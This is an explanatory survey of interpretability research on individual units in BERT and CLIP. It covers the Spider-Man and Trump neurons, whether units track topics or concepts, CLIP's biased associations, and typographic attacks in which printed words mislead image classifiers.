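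Some of BERT's units did, however, track something that holds across datasets. For each unit and each common word, the team divided a dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this should happen in 1.7 per cent of cases in a single dataset and almost never in all four at once, but it happened in all four in 1.9 per cent of cases. The words with the most steady trends were ones like "can", "are" and "was", not the kind of concept that people had read into the top sentences.

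The result for random directions seems to contradict the rotation test on AlexNet, in which random mixtures did much worse than single units. The networks are very different, which may explain the discrepancy. The tests also differ in how easily a direction can pass. Bau's program had to choose a label from a fixed list and match it to regions in thousands of pictures, while Bolukbasi's annotators could name any pattern they noticed in ten sentences. People find meaning much more easily when they can choose any label after seeing the examples, which is how researchers label most famous units.

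Image collections have biases, such as ImageNet's abundance of dogs, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that researchers can't avoid choosing which examples to use, because any reading of a unit is a distribution of activations over examples that somebody selected. Writing a few examples by hand fixes details without declaring them, and real text varies in ways that nobody can describe. The paper therefore proposes that researchers state what population of examples they used.

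### When other evidence supports the pictures

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant it to be used alone. Olah and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and described it as a building block to combine with other tools. On this view, a label is credible when several different tests support it.

That reply is good if the tests can fail independently. Visualisations and top photographs are poorly suited to this because both show only the extreme of a unit's activation range. In the occlusion study, participants who saw five photographs and four visualisations did no better than those who saw only one kind.

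*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top dataset examples show what accompanies a high activation, not what causes it. The most useful additional evidence therefore comes from interventions and from measurements across a neuron's whole activation range.

The case for the curve detectors also rests on artificial curves, handmade weights and photographs from the whole range of activations, so most of it would hold even if all the optimised pictures were misleading. The case for the tree units in the church-generating network would also hold, because it rests on ablation. So would the case for unit 150, the aeroplane detector in VGG-16, which Bau and colleagues tested on pictures from a different collection.

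The reply works less well for the dog-head and car circuits. Their weights are a different kind of evidence, but we can interpret a weight only if we already know what the units at both ends detect, and the labels for those units came partly from the same kinds of pictures.

It helps least with unit 4e:55, because the main evidence for its two triggers is a set of optimised pictures. These pictures are a good reason to suspect that the unit responds to both cats and cars, but confirming this would take, among other things, photographs from across the unit's whole range of activation.

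## The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons in CLIP

The study of CLIP by Goh and colleagues began with pictures that strongly excite a unit, as did the case for InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit. Goh and Michael Petrov noticed the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. For a few units, the team then examined pictures from the whole range of activation, including those that suppressed the unit.

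### How CLIP learned from captions

CLIP is a pair of networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both on 400 million internet pictures and the text that came with them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They collected the pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles, so they presumably included Spider-Man and Donald Trump.

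Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and compares every picture with every caption. The similarity of picture i and caption j, written sᵢⱼ, is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers. CLIP's probability for the right caption of picture i is

p = exp(sᵢᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ ÷ τ)

where τ is a number, also learned in training, that controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability, along with the probability of the right picture for each caption. The right caption competes with 32,767 wrong ones, so training favours units that detect anything in a picture that helps to predict its caption. In a photograph of a politician at a microphone, that includes who is speaking.

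CLIP's image side receives only pixels, never the caption. When Goh and colleagues report that a unit responds to the word "spider", they mean that it fires for a *picture* of the word, such as printed letters on a plain background. CLIP was not separately trained to read, and presumably learned to because the words in a picture often help to predict the caption.

*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) reported a similar unit in an earlier model. The unit fired for Halle Berry's face and for her name, but not for other people or their names. That model received names as a separate text input, so it did not have to recognize words in images. The unit was in a layer that combined the image and text inputs.

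### Unit 244

The Spider-Man neuron is unit 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image side uses about four times as much computation as ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Goh and colleagues set it beside the human Halle Berry cell and unit 483 of InceptionV1, which detects people in general:

| | Halle Berry cell | CLIP unit 244 | InceptionV1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
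| Photographs | Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Berry | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | No significant response to faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The contrast with unit 483 shows that CLIP's unit differs in kind from the best-known earlier detectors. We can't tell why from this comparison alone, because the two networks differ in their training pictures, task and design. Goh and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

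Unit 244 matches the human cell less closely than it appears to in the table. The Halle Berry cell did not fire for other images of Catwoman. Unit 244 fires for heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films, whereas a unit that represented only Spider-Man should not fire for his enemies.

The team found other parallels with recordings from patients. CLIP has a *Star Wars* unit, as one patient did. It has no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the television series *Friends* fires for her. This broader label seems right for the CLIP unit, and defenders of grandmother cells might offer a similar one for the human Aniston cell.

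*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared whole networks with scans of the human hippocampus, where concept cells occur. Networks trained on more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text, consistently explained the scans better than single-input networks did. Each point in such a scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the result can't show that any unit in CLIP resembles any one cell.

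### How many units are like this?

Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 per cent of them interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic but made up of interpretable parts, and 6 per cent uninterpretable so far. With such a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64 to 88 per cent.

The larger uncertainty is what "interpretable" means. Goh and colleagues judged the units themselves and did not report judging random mixtures of units in the same way. When Bolukbasi and colleagues made that comparison for BERT, people saw patterns as often in random mixtures as in single units. Goh and colleagues say that in their experience CLIP's units are easier to interpret than random directions, but they give no figures. However, they had richer evidence than Bolukbasi's annotators, who read ten sentences. For each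 unit, they typically looked at visualisations, the photographs that most activated it, and the English words that most activated it when drawn as images. A label that fits both the photographs and the words is less likely to be an accident.

Some of the units respond to very broad subjects, such as seasons, art styles, emotions and the number of times an object appears in a picture. A "yellow" unit fires for the colour and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) also reports multimodal colour units in earlier layers than the one Goh's team studied.

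In RN50x4, 64 units, or 2.5 per cent of the layer, had place names or other geographical words as all five of their strongest words, and the team estimates that about 4 per cent of units respond to regions. Many of these units fire for the right part of an unlabelled world map. A "positivity" unit responds to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias", which are spelled too differently for shared spelling to explain the response. CLIP can also recognise Arabic or Chinese script and associate it with a region, but the team found no case in which it mapped a word in such a script to its meaning.

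Ordinary feature visualisation copes badly with units like these, because it tends to show only one kind of trigger or to blend several into a muddle. Goh devised a method called faceted feature visualisation, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme:

1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, and a set of ordinary images.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations in an early layer. Its weights, w, record which early units are typical of the theme.
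3. Optimise a picture x to maximise f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of early activations and f is the rest of the calculation up to the unit being studied. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much each early activation affects that unit, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The second term therefore rewards a picture for exciting the unit *through* features typical of the theme. With the face theme, for example, the emotion units yield smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces.

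The pictures are easier to read than ordinary visualisations, but they tend to show a face because the researcher has asked for one. They are therefore better evidence of what sort of face activates a unit than of whether faces contribute much to its activation. Geirhos and colleagues' objections to feature visualisation presumably apply here too.

### The Trump neuron from top to bottom

Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The training data dates from 2019, and they suspect that 2016 data would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. The Trump neuron fires for photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and for political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

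Nick Cammarata made a conditional-probability plot to see what the unit responds to at weaker activations. He divided the range from the lowest activation to the highest into equal bands, then ran pictures like those CLIP was trained on through the network until each band held a fixed number. Filling the extreme bands can take millions of pictures. He then sorted about 650 pictures into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The plot shows the share of each category in each band.

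Activations have no natural scale, so the plot shows them in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the pictures were related to Trump. Values that high would essentially never occur in a bell curve, but the distribution of CLIP's activations has much thicker tails.

Blind labelling prevents the labeller from adjusting a label to suit an activation, but the categories can still be broad. "Related to Trump", for example, includes a red hat with a slogan on it as well as pictures of him.

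Pictures connected with black and gay rights strongly suppressed the unit. Only four of the labelled pictures fit this description, so the team took the top ten image search results for each of "black rights" and "gay rights", without looking at their activations first. Most of these images produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. suppressed the unit more than general symbols such as raised fists.

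It is unclear what the network does with this pattern. These negative values arise before the unit applies its final function, which turns them into zero. Later steps therefore receive the same zero from this unit for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that gives it a negative value.

### Why the plot cannot show what the unit misses

The plot answers the question "if the unit fires this strongly, how likely is it that the picture relates to Trump?" This is the unit's precision. It doesn't answer the reverse question, "if the picture shows Trump, how likely is the unit to fire strongly?", which concerns its recall. Invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that a collection of 10 million pictures includes 10,000 of Trump, spread over three bands:

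| Activation (invented example) | All pictures | Pictures of Trump | Share that the plot would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 10 to 30 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 30% |
| Below 10 | 9,990,000 | 6,350 | 0.06% |

The plot would look excellent, with the share of Trump pictures climbing to 95 per cent in the top band. But that band would hold fewer than a tenth of all the Trump pictures, and nearly two-thirds would be in the bottom band. A labeller who sampled 50 pictures from the bottom band would probably find none of Trump, because the band also contains millions of other pictures. The Monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied had this weakness.

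Goh and colleagues recognised the problem and made a second plot that starts from the person instead of the activation. They searched for pictures of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed any without a clear view of the face, and calculated the unit's median activation for each person. The unit responded most strongly to Trump, and more weakly to Mike Pence, his vice-president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist.

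Everyone pictured was at a microphone, so the unit can't simply be detecting politicians giving speeches. The plot also partly measures recall, but clear photographs from a popular search engine are the easiest cases, and the unit may do worse on a blurred figure in a crowd.

Studying the full range of activations was most useful for a unit that responds to East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Its medium activations, which are far more common, depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top images would have labelled it a detector of national symbols and missed its more common response to ethnicity.

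### How the units combine

The team also trained a simple classifier to sort ImageNet's pictures into 1,000 categories, using an average of only three of CLIP's units for each category. The right category was among its five best guesses 56.4 per cent of the time. This is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing, so a few units carry a lot of information about each category.

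The units that the classifier used for many kinds of bird responded to birds in general, and similar groups of units responded to dogs and stringed instruments. These groups roughly resemble the hierarchy of WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet took its categories. CLIP never received WordNet's hierarchy, so Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems. However, CLIP learned from millions of captions in which people used words like "bird" and "dog".

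The classifier was an addition, so its weights don't show how CLIP itself uses the units. For that, the researchers approximated the match between a picture and a caption as

score ≈ xᵀWt ÷ (|x| |t|)

where x is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, t is the text side's output and W is a fixed table of weights. For a given caption, Wt assigns one weight to each unit. The formula ignores the step in which CLIP decides which parts of the picture count most, and the team describes the approximation as somewhat extreme.

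They applied it to sentences such as "I am feeling bored" and looked for the few units that best distinguished each emotion from the others. The results read like sums:

- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

Each term on the right is the label of a unit. To check the sums, the team ran a blank image through CLIP, raised the activation of the top unit in each sum, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. Because this is an intervention, it is some evidence that these units have a functional role.

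Still, the procedure selects whatever separates one emotion word from the rest, so the sums aren't definitions. The team then removed by hand the units that responded to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words). Some of the remaining terms have little to do with what people mean by the emotion. "Embarrassed" includes a unit for the years 2000 to 2012, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture.

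The check also tests only half of what a functional role requires. Raising a unit's activation can show that the unit can push the output towards a word, but not that CLIP needs it. Goh and colleagues do not report switching off the Trump unit to test whether CLIP could still match his photographs to his name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) comes closer to such a test in language models. It describes units in Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression makes the model lose facts about one particular person or thing, although the effect was weaker and less consistent in other model families.

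### Cases that don't fit

The clearest gap is San Francisco, for which researchers at OpenAI found neither a single unit nor a neat combination of simpler units, such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the city is represented by a direction across many units or by some more complex structure. Learned directions seem a promising place to look, since *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger sparse autoencoders find more features in CLIP that respond to a single subject.

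Other units respond to more than one subject. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" because their subjects overlap superficially in one form, here the spelling of a word, but are otherwise different. The cat-and-car unit is not of this kind, since its subjects have no obvious link. The team offers three possible explanations for conjoined units. The overlap may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large print. Or a shared form may make it easier to pack two subjects into one unit. They add that the links could be coincidences, since each subject takes so many forms that two subjects may well overlap somewhere.

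Later work found a related confusion on CLIP's text side. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that contributed unexpectedly to CLIP's answers. Among more than 220 failures, one recurring kind involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. The image side may well separate the two things, but the single word matches both. The confusion comes from the shared English word rather than from any likeness between the things.

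Some of CLIP's associations are harmful. One unit responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association was limited to this unit, the team compared the whole layer's responses to pictures of words. They subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words, because the network responds similarly to all pictures of black letters on white. Without this step, "terrorism" and "Muslim" would have a similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical, but so would many unrelated pairs. After the subtraction, "terrorist" still had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror".

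OpenAI also describes an immigration unit that responds to Latin America. Such associations come from what people post and write, but they are not part of the concept of terrorism or of immigration. Someone who has the concept of terrorism knows that a mosque isn't an instance of it.

### A topic or a concept?

Goh and colleagues preferred a comparison with topics, an idea from language processing, to the label "concept neuron". A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A topic feature is a quantity that is high for words that tend to appear together. For politics, these might include "senator", "ballot" and "campaign", even though they name different kinds of things.

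A concept sorts things into instances and non-instances, so a unit for the concept of Trump should fire for a bad drawing of him but not for his hat or his vice-president. A topic feature should fire for all of them, more strongly the closer the connection. The Trump unit behaves like a topic feature. Goh and colleagues describe it as a landscape of associations in which Trump himself is "simply the tallest peak".

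CLIP's responses to pictures of words support the same conclusion. In an ordinary word embedding, the nearest neighbours of "France" are other countries or places, such as Austria, Belgium and Europe. When the team compared CLIP's responses to pictures of words, the neighbours of "France" included "French", "Paris", "Notre" and "Francis". Some of these are associated with France and others only look like the word, but none is another country.

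OpenAI's announcement of the article was bolder. OpenAI wrote that the Spider-Man neuron bears "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron, and that CLIP's concepts cover a large part of the "human visual lexicon". It also acknowledged difficulties, including the missing San Francisco unit. But the resemblance it stressed is in the range of forms that excite the neurons, and they differ in what they don't respond to.

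The topic reading fits the evidence better, but CLIP could still have the concept, because a network could combine a topic unit with others to pick out one person. The Trump unit contributes to CLIP's representation of Pence, so other units must help tell the two men apart. If CLIP has a concept of Trump that excludes Pence, it probably depends on the Trump unit and those other units together.

### What single units contribute to the output

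*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studied what individual units contribute to the output of ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with a different design from Goh's. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and keeps and updates a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list from which it computes the output. Components called attention heads move information between these lists.

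Ablation works badly in this model, because many units encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss of one. A unit's direct contribution to the output is also negligible. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured its contribution through the attention heads in later layers:

φ = Σ pᵢ × aᵢₕ × vₕ, summed over patches i and later heads h

Here pᵢ is the unit's activation at patch i, aᵢₕ is head h's attention weight on that patch, and vₕ is the fixed direction in which the head passes the unit's signal to the output. When the researchers replaced these contributions with their averages for every unit in layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. Replacing the activations themselves, as an ordinary ablation does, left accuracy at 52.3 per cent, which understates the units' importance because later layers partly compensated for the change.

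Each unit's contribution mattered for fewer than 2 per cent of images, and it pointed in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP represents pictures and captions in the same space, so the team could describe that direction as a weighted sum of phrases. Most descriptions covered several subjects. The phrases for unit 2914 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, and its single-word descriptions included "yacht" and "cabriolet". Allowing up to 128 phrases per unit is bound to make units look mixed, but the pictures to which these units contributed most were mixed too.

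The mixtures also affect CLIP's answers. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, the team searched the descriptions of 100 important units for words that counted towards "deer" but had nothing to do with deer. They then used an image generator to make pictures of dogs with the things those words described. CLIP classified about 23% of these pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from randomly chosen units. For four other pairs of categories, the method caused the intended mistake in 5% to 8% of pictures.

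These results seem to conflict with the survey in which Goh and colleagues found 76 per cent of units interpretable. This may be partly because the two groups studied different model designs. Goh's units are in the last convolutional layer, with one step between them and the output, while the units that matter most in ViT-B/32 are several layers from the end.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) came closer to Goh's units by studying the last convolutional layer of RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. The next step in the network has 48 attention heads, each of which uses the units differently. If a unit had one meaning for the rest of the network, a single direction should capture what it contributes through all the heads. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent when Bu and Gandelsman allowed each unit only one direction,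 but didn't fall when they allowed one for each pairing of a unit with a head.

A unit can contribute something different through each head. Unit 624 responds to butterflies, but its largest contributions through head 21 come from pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Even the contributions of a single unit through a single head often mix subjects. A unit's contribution can also be hard to guess from the pictures it responds to. Unit 1300 responds to pictures of people, but the words that best match its main direction in the output are "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated".

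## Whether CLIP's neurons track the thing, the word or the caption

CLIP's Spider-Man unit fires for a photograph of Spider-Man and for a picture of the word "spider". It may represent one concept that the network recognizes in either kind of picture. Or it may only add the signals of two detectors, one for masks and webs and one for a string of letters, which training joined because both help to predict the same captions. Showing the object and the word separately can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the unit will fire each time. Researchers have therefore used pictures of an object with the name of something else written on it.

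### Typographic attacks

Goh and colleagues put misleading words on pictures to see how CLIP's classifications changed, and called this a typographic attack. To measure how often it works, they printed the same text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's activations, then sorted the pictures into ImageNet's categories. Without the added text, 74.2 per cent of the answers were correct. An attack succeeded if it changed the top answer to the target category.

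| Added text | Target category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team found "shark" by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked as attacks. It found the other three texts by looking at what individual units respond to. For example, OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that fires for piggy banks and for "$$$". So the units' responses to writing predicted mistakes that CLIP would make, which is some evidence that the units affect the output. However, the team does not report repeating the attacks with the units switched off. The rates are also weak evidence about words in general, because the team chose texts it expected to work.

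The errors show that CLIP does more than match spellings, since "trash" and "waste container" share no words. A probe trained to recognise bins from photographs also responds to the word "trash", so the word and the object must produce overlapping activations. But a unit that adds the outputs of two separate detectors would produce the same overlap as a unit for one concept.

The best-known example is an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". A person who reads the label thinks of an iPod but still sees an apple, because she distinguishes the object from what the writing refers to. CLIP's training does little to teach this distinction, since captions often repeat the writing in a picture. When Goh and colleagues printed "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability CLIP assigned to "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent and that of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. "Pizza"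 is an absurd description of the animal but a sensible guess at what the caption mentions.

### The Stroop effect

Writing interferes with human perception too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that fluent readers can't prevent this interference, and that it doesn't affect children who haven't learned to read.

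Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify the colour in the same kind of picture. CLIP does the same amount of calculation for every picture, so it can't slow down for a hard one, and instead it had a very high error rate.

The comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that people and CLIP share a mechanism. People usually name the right colour, so they must have some way of selecting the answer that fits the question. CLIP's image encoder has no information about the question, so it can't favour the ink over the word when the question is about colour. Its errors might come from this missing step. Interference by itself is also weak evidence of a shared concept, because two unrelated signals can interfere whenever they compete to determine one answer.

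### Does it matter what the word means?

A related effect in people gives a better test. When people categorise a picture with the wrong word printed on it, the word slows them more if it is close in meaning to the pictured object. "Cat" on a picture of a dog should therefore slow them more than "chair". Psychologists disagree about what stage this happens at, but most assume that written words and pictures activate the same representations of meaning.

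Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, tested whether CLIP shows the same pattern. They printed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures, which gave 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words were broad, such as "animal", and 138 were specific, such as "dog". CLIP had to choose a label from either the broad words or the specific ones. The researchers then counted how often the printed word changed the label that CLIP had given the plain picture:

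| | CLIP chooses a broad label | CLIP chooses a specific label |
|---|---|---|
| Broad word on the picture | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific word on the picture | 28.3% | 74.0% |

CLIP's answer changed most often when the printed word was one of the options. It also changed in many cases where the word wasn't an option, and some of the new labels were related to the word, so CLIP seems to pick up at least some of the word's meaning.

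Lemesle and colleagues used a word embedding to measure how similar in meaning the printed word was to CLIP's original label. The similarities had much the same distribution for words that changed CLIP's answer as for words that didn't, under all four conditions. If CLIP were like people, the words that changed its answer should have been closer in meaning to the picture. Similar spelling made no difference either. The researchers got the same result with five other CLIP image encoders, including RN50x4, the model with the Spider-Man unit. CLIP did change its answer more readily when it had been less confident about the plain picture.

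Lemesle and colleagues compared CLIP's outputs for 156 pictures with one another. Printing the same word on every picture made the outputs more alike, but they still clustered by category, and the words "animal" and "person" had similar effects on the clusters. If the word "animal" acted like a picture of an animal, it should have affected some categories differently from others. The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder does not represent written words and pictured things in a shared way.

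This is the best evidence here against a human-like shared concept, but it has limits. In people, a delay can reveal a weak effect even when the answer is right, whereas CLIP's label changes only if the word's label becomes the most probable. A small effect of meaning could therefore have altered the probabilities without changing many labels. The analysis also covers the output as a whole, so it could miss a few shared units among many separate ones.

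Part of the error came from the wording of the caption, because "a photo of a dog" is also a fair description of a photograph of the word "dog". When the researchers used a caption that named the printed word and said it was written over a picture of something else, the share of answers the word changed fell from 74.0 to 34.9 per cent for specific words and specific labels. Even then, the word changed more than 30 per cent of answers in every condition, and closeness in meaning still didn't matter.

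### Separating spelling from seeing

Other experiments found some overlap between CLIP's representations of words and things. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) used only CLIP's image side to match photographs with pictures of written category names. CLIP chose the right name for 10.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, where guessing among 1,000 names would score 0.1 per cent. For photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it scored 15.6 per cent, against about 0.3 per cent for guessing. So a picture of the word "playground" produces an output a little like that of a photograph of a playground. The overlap is small, though. When CLIP used its text side to represent the names, it scored 56.7 per cent on ImageNet and 37.3 per cent on the scenes.

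CLIP can also read meaningless words. The team made 20,000 random strings of letters and tested whether CLIP could match a picture of each string with the right text. It did so for 61.8 per cent of them, compared with 76.4 per cent of real words. Some of its reading must therefore work letter by letter, without involving a concept.

Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to separate CLIP's ability to recognize spelling from its other visual abilities. CLIP describes each picture with 512 numbers, which the team converted into a shorter list by multiplying them by a matrix of weights, W. Using photographs, images of written strings and photographs with strings printed on them, they trained one version of W to keep information about spelling and discard everything else, and another to do the reverse. A penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, kept the rows of W nearly perpendicular and close to length one, so that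 W would select information already in CLIP's output without stretching or distorting it.

| Task | Original CLIP | Spelling kept | Spelling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a plain photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Name a photograph with a string printed on it | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match a picture of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string to its text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

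The version with 64 numbers was better than the original for recognizing written words, and it contained almost no information about objects. The version with 256 numbers could hardly be used to recognize words, but it scored only six points lower on plain photographs. This is roughly what one would expect if CLIP had separate detectors for words and things. It doesn't prove that CLIP normally keeps them separate, because W was trained to separate them. It also leaves open whether particular units combine the two, since W acts on the final output of the image side.

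### Which parts of CLIP do the reading

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where transformer-based CLIP models process printed words. They trained two simple classifiers at each layer, one to name the object in a picture and the other to name the word printed on it. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word stayed low for the first half of the network and then rose sharply.

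The rise came just after a few attention heads that attended unusually strongly to the area where the researchers had placed text. In one model, the head that did this most strongly also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs. The printed word's influence on CLIP's answer fell when the researchers made such heads attend less to the picture and rose when they made them attend more. Switching off at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary photographs by less than one point.

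This intervention shows that a few heads carry the effect of the writing, but not whether those heads represent letters or meanings. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, broke each head's output into simpler features. In some heads, most features responded to one kind of object, such as mallards. In others, the pictures that activated a feature most strongly had only similar lettering in common. One such feature grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor", so it seemed to follow the shapes of letters. Many heads fitted neither group clearly, and Liu and colleagues left those unassigned. Suppressing the heads that responded to lettering raised average accuracy from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on photographs with misleading labels that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected.

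These results suggest that CLIP uses separate detectors for the word and the thing through most of the calculation. Both could still lead to a shared concept, since people also need different skills to read a name and to recognise a face. The Halle Berry cell responded to both her photograph and her written name, and a person's concept cell for iPods would presumably fire when she read the label on the apple. She would still see an apple, because the rest of her brain registers that the iPod is only a word. CLIP's mistake may therefore come less from the unit that responds to both than from the rest of the network failing to record whether the image showed the object or only its name.

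### Do newer models make the same mistake?

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, and made a copy of each of the 1,162 photographs with the word covered. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
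| CLIP RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's two CLIP models chose the word about two times in three. With the word visible, CLIP models of the same design scored between 68 and 92 per cent, depending on which collection of captioned pictures they were trained on. The chat models did much better but still made mistakes. The newest chat model tested dates from May 2025, so later models may do better.

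The LLaVA models combine a language model with the image side of the same CLIP ViT-L-14-336 that scored 33.9 per cent by itself. With a large enough language model, the combination scored 84.9 per cent, so the image side must preserve a good deal of information about the object even when CLIP's answer is the word. This may be partly because LLaVA also uses the numbers for separate patches of the picture, as Hufe and colleagues note, and the object and the sticky note are in different places. LLaVA is also asked what the picture shows, while CLIP only compares the picture with two labels.

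In some of these combined models, the meaning of a word does affect how they describe a picture. Xie and Alanwar showed six of them photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. The models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to give the colour in the picture when asked for the colour of "the banana" instead of "the object". Naming the object had no such effect for things without a usual colour. This result is closer to the human pattern than anything Lemesle and colleagues found in CLIP, although they put the word in the picture rather than in the question.

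### Did the captions supply the concepts?

CLIP's sensitivity to written words probably comes from the captions it was trained on, and the same may be true of its more abstract units. Researchers often train language models on pictures or other data to try to connect their words to the world. In CLIP, the influence may have run the other way, from language to vision, which Goh and colleagues call "inverse grounding". Language models tend to learn topics, and CLIP's text and image sides have to produce matching outputs, so either the text side must lose its topics or the image side must develop visual versions of them.

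Some of CLIP's associations fit this argument very well. Its Spider-Man unit also responds to Peter Parker, Spider-Man's civilian identity. As a group, the units that respond to Russia on a map also respond strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that became a white nationalist symbol in the United States and that Russia allegedly promoted. Goh and colleagues suspect that Russians would not see Pepe as a symbol of their country. Nothing in the shape of a frog or a map suggests this connection, so it most likely came from what people wrote.

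A network could learn some of the other links from pictures alone. Materzyńska and colleagues point out that signs, labels and packaging often put a word next to the thing it names. A network trained without captions might therefore learn that the word "stop" goes with red octagons.

A natural comparison for CLIP is Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn from pictures without captions or category labels. They learn mainly by producing similar outputs for different parts of the same picture. This rewards them for connecting a spider's legs with its body, but doesn't directly reward them for connecting a photograph of a spider with the letters "spider" on a blank page, or a masked hero with the name of a man who looks nothing like him.

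Xie and Alanwar describe research in which large networks trained without language matched or beat CLIP at supplying the visual information for answering questions about pictures, including questions that required reading text or charts. These networks were still improving at seven billion weights, where CLIP had stopped. Captions are therefore not necessary for learning most of the visual distinctions that such questions depend on. But answering questions also requires a language component, which can connect the letters "spider" to spiders even if the image network preserves only the letters' shapes. Good scores therefore don't show that the image network makes this connection itself, or that it has units like CLIP's.

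There is evidence that some broad visual categories don't depend on captions or other human descriptions. Lemesle and colleagues found that CLIP and two ordinary image classifiers each produced similar outputs for pictures of the same broad kind, such as faces, bodies or animals. People chose the classifiers' training categories, so their agreement with CLIP is weak evidence that the groups come from the world. But earlier research had found similar clusters in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and monkeys had no human labels to learn from. Le and colleagues also found face and cat units in a network trained on unlabelled video frames, although the cat unit was not very accurate.

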